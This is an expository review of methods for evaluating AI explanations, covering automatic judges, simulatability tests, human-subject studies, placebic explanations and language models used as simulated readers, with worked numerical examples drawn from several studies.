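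For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, all of whom said that automatic judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to evaluate explanations and similar texts. The five who worked at large technology companies almost always defaulted to automatic judges because human ratings took too long. A professor described a compromise in which people rate a small subset and the researchers compare those ratings with the automatic scores.

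The interviewees did not simply trust the scores. One said the most important problem was "making sense of the score", and another trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. Comparing scores with one's own judgement can expose a bad metric, but checking only a few cases may reveal little about the rest. One interviewee admitted that their team usually looked at a sample of the explanations and found this unsatisfactory.

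Hossain and colleagues then built a tool that shows the evidence behind three automatic scores for explanations of answers about images. One question was about the relationship between a cow and a sheep. The model wrongly answered that it was symbiotic, but its explanation also mentioned competition. The explanation got a perfect score for covering the relevant concepts because it named both animals. Another score divides the support for the model's answer by the total support for all possible answers. A natural language inference model put the support at 0.915 for symbiosis and 0.995 for competition, so the score was 0.915 / 1.91, or 0.48. A user who sees these figures can tell that the explanation supports both answers, which the score of 0.48 alone does not show.

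In a test, 16 participants identified an average of 2.44 possible problems each in ten minutes with the tool and 1.69 with a simpler, spreadsheet-like display of the same information. Nobody checked whether these were real problems. The tool did not significantly change how much participants trusted the metrics.

Screening can work even if a judge makes many mistakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 explanations contain an illogical step, and a judge detects 92% of these and wrongly flags 10.4% of the rest, the rates that o4-mini achieved on single steps. It would flag 460 bad explanations and 988 good ones, so people would need to read 1,448 explanations instead of 10,000. The other 8,552 would include 40 bad explanations.

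These rates will not hold for every task, so people also need to read a random sample of the explanations the judge did not flag. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, probably fewer than 1% of the unflagged explanations are bad.

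## Whether an explanation helps its reader

A rating from a person or a language model is an opinion about an explanation. Readers may like an explanation and still learn nothing from it, so some researchers test what readers can do after reading it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, distinguish how well users believe they understand a system (perceived understanding) from how accurately they understand it (actual understanding). They recommend measuring both, because users who overestimate their understanding may rely on the system too much, and those who underestimate it may rely on the system too little.

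### Predicting what the system will do

Simulatability tests whether readers actually understand a system. They predict its answers without an explanation and then with one, and the researcher subtracts the first accuracy from the second.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan if the repayments exceed half of the applicant's income, and also refuses everyone from one postcode area. A reader who knows only about Mara's refusal guesses that the model refuses anyone earning less than 2,600 euros a month. The bank then explains, "We refuse whenever repayments exceed half of income." The reader predicts six other decisions before and after reading this:

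| Income | Repayments | Model's decision | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 900 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2,000 | 900 | approve | refuse (wrong) | approve |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | refuse (postcode) | refuse | approve (wrong) |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | refuse | approve (wrong) | refuse |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | approve | approve | approve |

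Accuracy rises from 4/6 (67%) to 5/6 (83%), a gain of 17 percentage points. Because the gain is an average, it doesn't show the new mistake in the third row, where the reader had been right for the wrong reason. The reader's starting accuracy also limits the gain. A reader who already predicted five of the six decisions correctly could gain at most 17 points. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible, which here gives 17/33, or about half.

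When readers are tested on how well they can predict a system's output, the explanation must not reveal that output. A letter that begins "We refused the loan because" makes the refusal trivial to predict. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore shows explanations only while the reader is learning how a system behaves, and withholds them when the reader predicts its output for new cases.

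### Twenty-eight people and two language models

Another solution is to show readers a model's explanation of one answer and have them predict its answer to an altered version of the question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no and explained why. People and LLM judges then predicted whether it would still answer no if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

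The explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15. It made little difference whether the model had written its reasoning before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

The 28 participants were students, most of whom used language models often, and they predicted only GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points even if all 700 predictions in each phase, 100 for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, were independent. The phase with explanations also came second, so practice may have contributed to both increases.

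Part of the gap between judges and people comes from the scoring. The judges could reply that they were unable to guess, which counted as an error, but people had to answer yes or no. The table shows GPT-4.1's results for one set of explanations and questions:

| | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it attempted | 76.8 | 91.9 |
| Correct when it attempted one | 86.0 | 88.1 |
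| Correct overall | 66.0 | 80.9 |

The overall gain is 15 points, mostly because GPT-4.1 attempted more questions. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have been about 77.6% without explanations and 85.0% with them, a gain of only 7 points.

The gain also depended on how the question changed. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-up questions freely. Hong and Roth based the other four on Grice's maxims, for example by replacing "all" with "some" or adding relevant facts. The table shows the results for GPT-4's explanations, with the judge's gains averaged over reasoning and later justifications.

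| Follow-up question | People without explanation (%) | People with explanation (%) | People's gain (points) | GPT-4.1's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 | −2 | 20 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 | 1 | 17 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 19 |
| Assumption reversed | 36 | 40 | 4 | 22 |
| Facts added | 76 | 82 | 6 | 1 |
| Key term replaced | 76 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
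| Stronger or weaker wording | 82 | 84 | 2 | 22 |

On questions that added facts, GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing from the explanations because it already predicted about 81% of the answers without them. People gained most on these questions, although the differences between their gains could easily be due to chance. A researcher who tested GPT-4.1 only on these questions would conclude that the explanations were nearly worthless, but would find them very useful if the questions changed the strength of the wording instead.

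The answers to some questions are also easy to predict without understanding anything. Across the full question sets, the models gave the same answer as before to 65% of questions with added facts, but to fewer than half of those written by GPT-4. Someone who always predicts that the answer will stay the same would therefore do better on the first kind than on the second.

The judges were poor substitutes for people on individual questions. GPT-3.5's predictions matched people's 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1, though more capable, was no closer to people, as the published breakdown implies 57% in both cases. Chance alone could produce about 50%, so neither judge did much better than chance.

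Participants' comments suggest when explanations help. Some successfully applied a criterion in the explanation to the new question. Others found that the explanation did not cover the condition that had changed. A persuasive but irrelevant detail led some participants to abandon a correct prediction. In Hong and Roth's example, an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from it that the model would call police work dangerous.

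### High ratings without better decisions

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of explanation that language models rate highly also improves decisions. A model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from its consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for each prediction into a short text for laypeople. In an earlier study, texts by these two models averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality.

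The same two models then played the part of readers with a limited background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgements in five experiments, the last of which used both normal and manipulated data:

| Task | Correct without text (%) | Correct with text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same task, repeated with a control text | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3 | 57.9 |
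| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a reliable forecast (normal data) | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast (manipulated data) | 30.0 | 15.0 |

None of the improvements was statistically significant, but the texts had little chance to help in these tasks. In most comparisons, the readers without a text already had the SHAP values and performance figures that it described. SHAP values also explain why a forecast is high or low, which may reveal little about how wrong it is. In the first two experiments, a reader who always estimated an error of 5 to 15% would have been right 48% of the time, slightly more often than the judges in any condition.

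The results were also unstable. The first two experiments appear to include the same condition with explanations, yet accuracy in that condition was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other, a larger difference than any gain in the table.

In the second experiment, Lukassen and colleagues used a control text to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any text at all. They shuffled the explanations so that every reader in the control condition received one written for a different week, with the same style and fluency but content that did not apply. Accuracy with mismatched texts was 45.8%. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a text, 3.90 with a mismatched one and 3.95 with the right one.

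Lukassen and colleagues concluded that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. The evidence for this is thin, although the conclusion is plausible, especially since an attentive reader should have become less confident after noticing that the figures belonged to another week. The rise with mismatched texts narrowly missed statistical significance, and both rises were small. In the first experiment, adding the text to the SHAP values and performance figures did not significantly raise confidence further, and there was no rise in the last three experiments.

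The clearest effect was harmful. For the last task, the researchers replaced the household's past consumption with implausibly low values in cold months and implausibly high ones in warm months. The language models explained the resulting forecasts as if the data were normal. The judges recognised 30% of the forecasts as unreliable without these explanations, but only 15% with them.

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any forecast, good or bad, which is dangerous when a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm. The judges were no worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. Without explanations, the odds that they would call a forecast reliable were about 8 times as high for normal data as for manipulated data. With explanations, they were about 10 times as high.

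All of these experiments used language models in place of human readers, so they do not show how people would behave. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text, but say that studies with people are the necessary next step.

### Misleading evidence from people

Tests that involve people can still be poor. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed participants photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

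In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers from the same two types of explanation. They trusted and preferred the explanations with similar meals, but the participants who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. The prediction task was therefore a misleading test of which explanations people would like in use.

Preference was also a poor guide to performance. Participants who made their own decisions noticed the AI's mistakes more often with the similar meals, the type of explanation they liked less. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a participant could discover by comparing the photograph with the examples.

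Buçinca and colleagues suggest that prediction tasks give misleading results because they force people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. A simulatability score may therefore measure what readers can learn from an explanation rather than what they will learn at work. Even asking participants to think aloud may make them put in more effort than usual. The decision task in this study was an online quiz about photographs, so it is only somewhat closer to real work.

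Evidence from professionals is scarcer. An article on AIhub describes a test in which LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter all failed to improve fraud analysts' decisions compared with the baseline. The analysts had to take time away from their regular work to participate, which helps explain why such tests are rare.

### Explanations without content

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic", after placebos, when it looks like an explanation but adds no useful information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used placebic explanations to test whether satisfaction ratings can identify explanations that teach people something.

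In one study, 189 Americans had to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Everyone practised on ten invented cases and saw the correct answers. One group also received useful explanations, another received contentless ones, and the third received none. For one person who should wait until 70, the contentless explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the most money in the long run. The useful explanation was that people who live long should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

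All three groups then worked through ten new cases without help:

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 |
| None | 2.87 |
| Contentless | 3.05 |

Participants who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who received contentless ones. Compared with participants who received no explanations, they earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy, but their errors were not significantly smaller. Yet people were equally satisfied with the program that gave useful explanations and the one that gave contentless ones.

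Satisfaction with the program was almost unrelated to a participant's errors (a correlation of −0.07). Participants who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39). Questions about what users have learned may therefore be more useful than questions about whether they liked the explanations.

Satisfaction ratings were just as uninformative in the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, where users given useful explanations solved puzzles better than those given contentless ones. Contentless explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation in either experiment, so the results do not show that people like whatever text they receive.

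Other studies give mixed results. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that, in a program that recommended healthy choices, contentless explanations raised trust as much as real ones did. But Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found that meaningful and meaningless heat maps affected users' confidence differently. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of a picture may be easier to recognise as useless than a well-written sentence that only restates the answer.

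### What a simulated reader can replace

Simulated readers are appealing because they are cheap. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 experimental set-ups with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They compared methods that explain a model's output through "concepts", patterns in its internal activity that researchers try to match with ideas people understand. Two Gemini models ranked the methods similarly, and all three simulated readers put the same method first. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove people would agree.

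A simulated reader may also succeed because it already knows the subject. In one of Poché and colleagues' tasks, a model inferred people's professions from their biographies. Explanations made no detectable difference when the simulated reader saw real category names, such as "surgeon", but clearly helped when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class 0".

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with explanations of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. A language model wrote the explanations without using any tools to examine that model. From these explanations, a simulated reader correctly predicted the effect of changes to the input 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the number of previous offences from the data and retrained the model, the score fell to 54%.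 This suggests that the explanations had reflected common assumptions about reoffending rather than knowledge of the particular model, although retraining may have changed the model in other ways that contributed to the drop.

Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of programs that play a computer game, where general knowledge is less helpful. Explanations written without tools scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were correct. When a language model checked its claims by running the game-playing program under changed conditions, fluency stayed about the same and 46% of the predictions were correct. The simulated reader chose the test cases from each explanation's claims, so some explanations may have received easier tests. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the better explanations helped people.

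Despite these problems, a simulated reader can provide evidence that an explanation contains usable information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, had one language model predict another's answers to altered questions. The second model's explanations of its own answers improved these predictions for every model tested. The paper also reports evidence that the explanations contained information unavailable to an outside observer.

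Simulated readers may also rank explanations correctly even when their scores differ from people's. Suppose people predict a system's answers with 60% accuracy after reading explanation A and 70% after reading B. A language model that scores 75% with A and 85% with B still ranks them correctly, because it is 15 points above people on both. If it scores 80% with A and 75% with B, the gap is uneven and the ranking is wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared people with 14 language models that can process images, using five studies of explanations, and found that agreement varied by model and task. A good match in one study is therefore weak evidence that a model will match people in another.

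Researchers still need studies with people to find out whether readers will pay attention to an explanation, how it will affect their confidence, and whether they will notice when the system is wrong. A language model playing a layperson doesn't have a layperson's workload or reasons to skip the text. Simulated readers are better suited to comparing large numbers of explanations before a study with people. Even then, a researcher should reject an explanation for not helping the simulated reader only if that reader had room to improve. Otherwise, the researcher might reject an explanation that helps people because they know less than the model.
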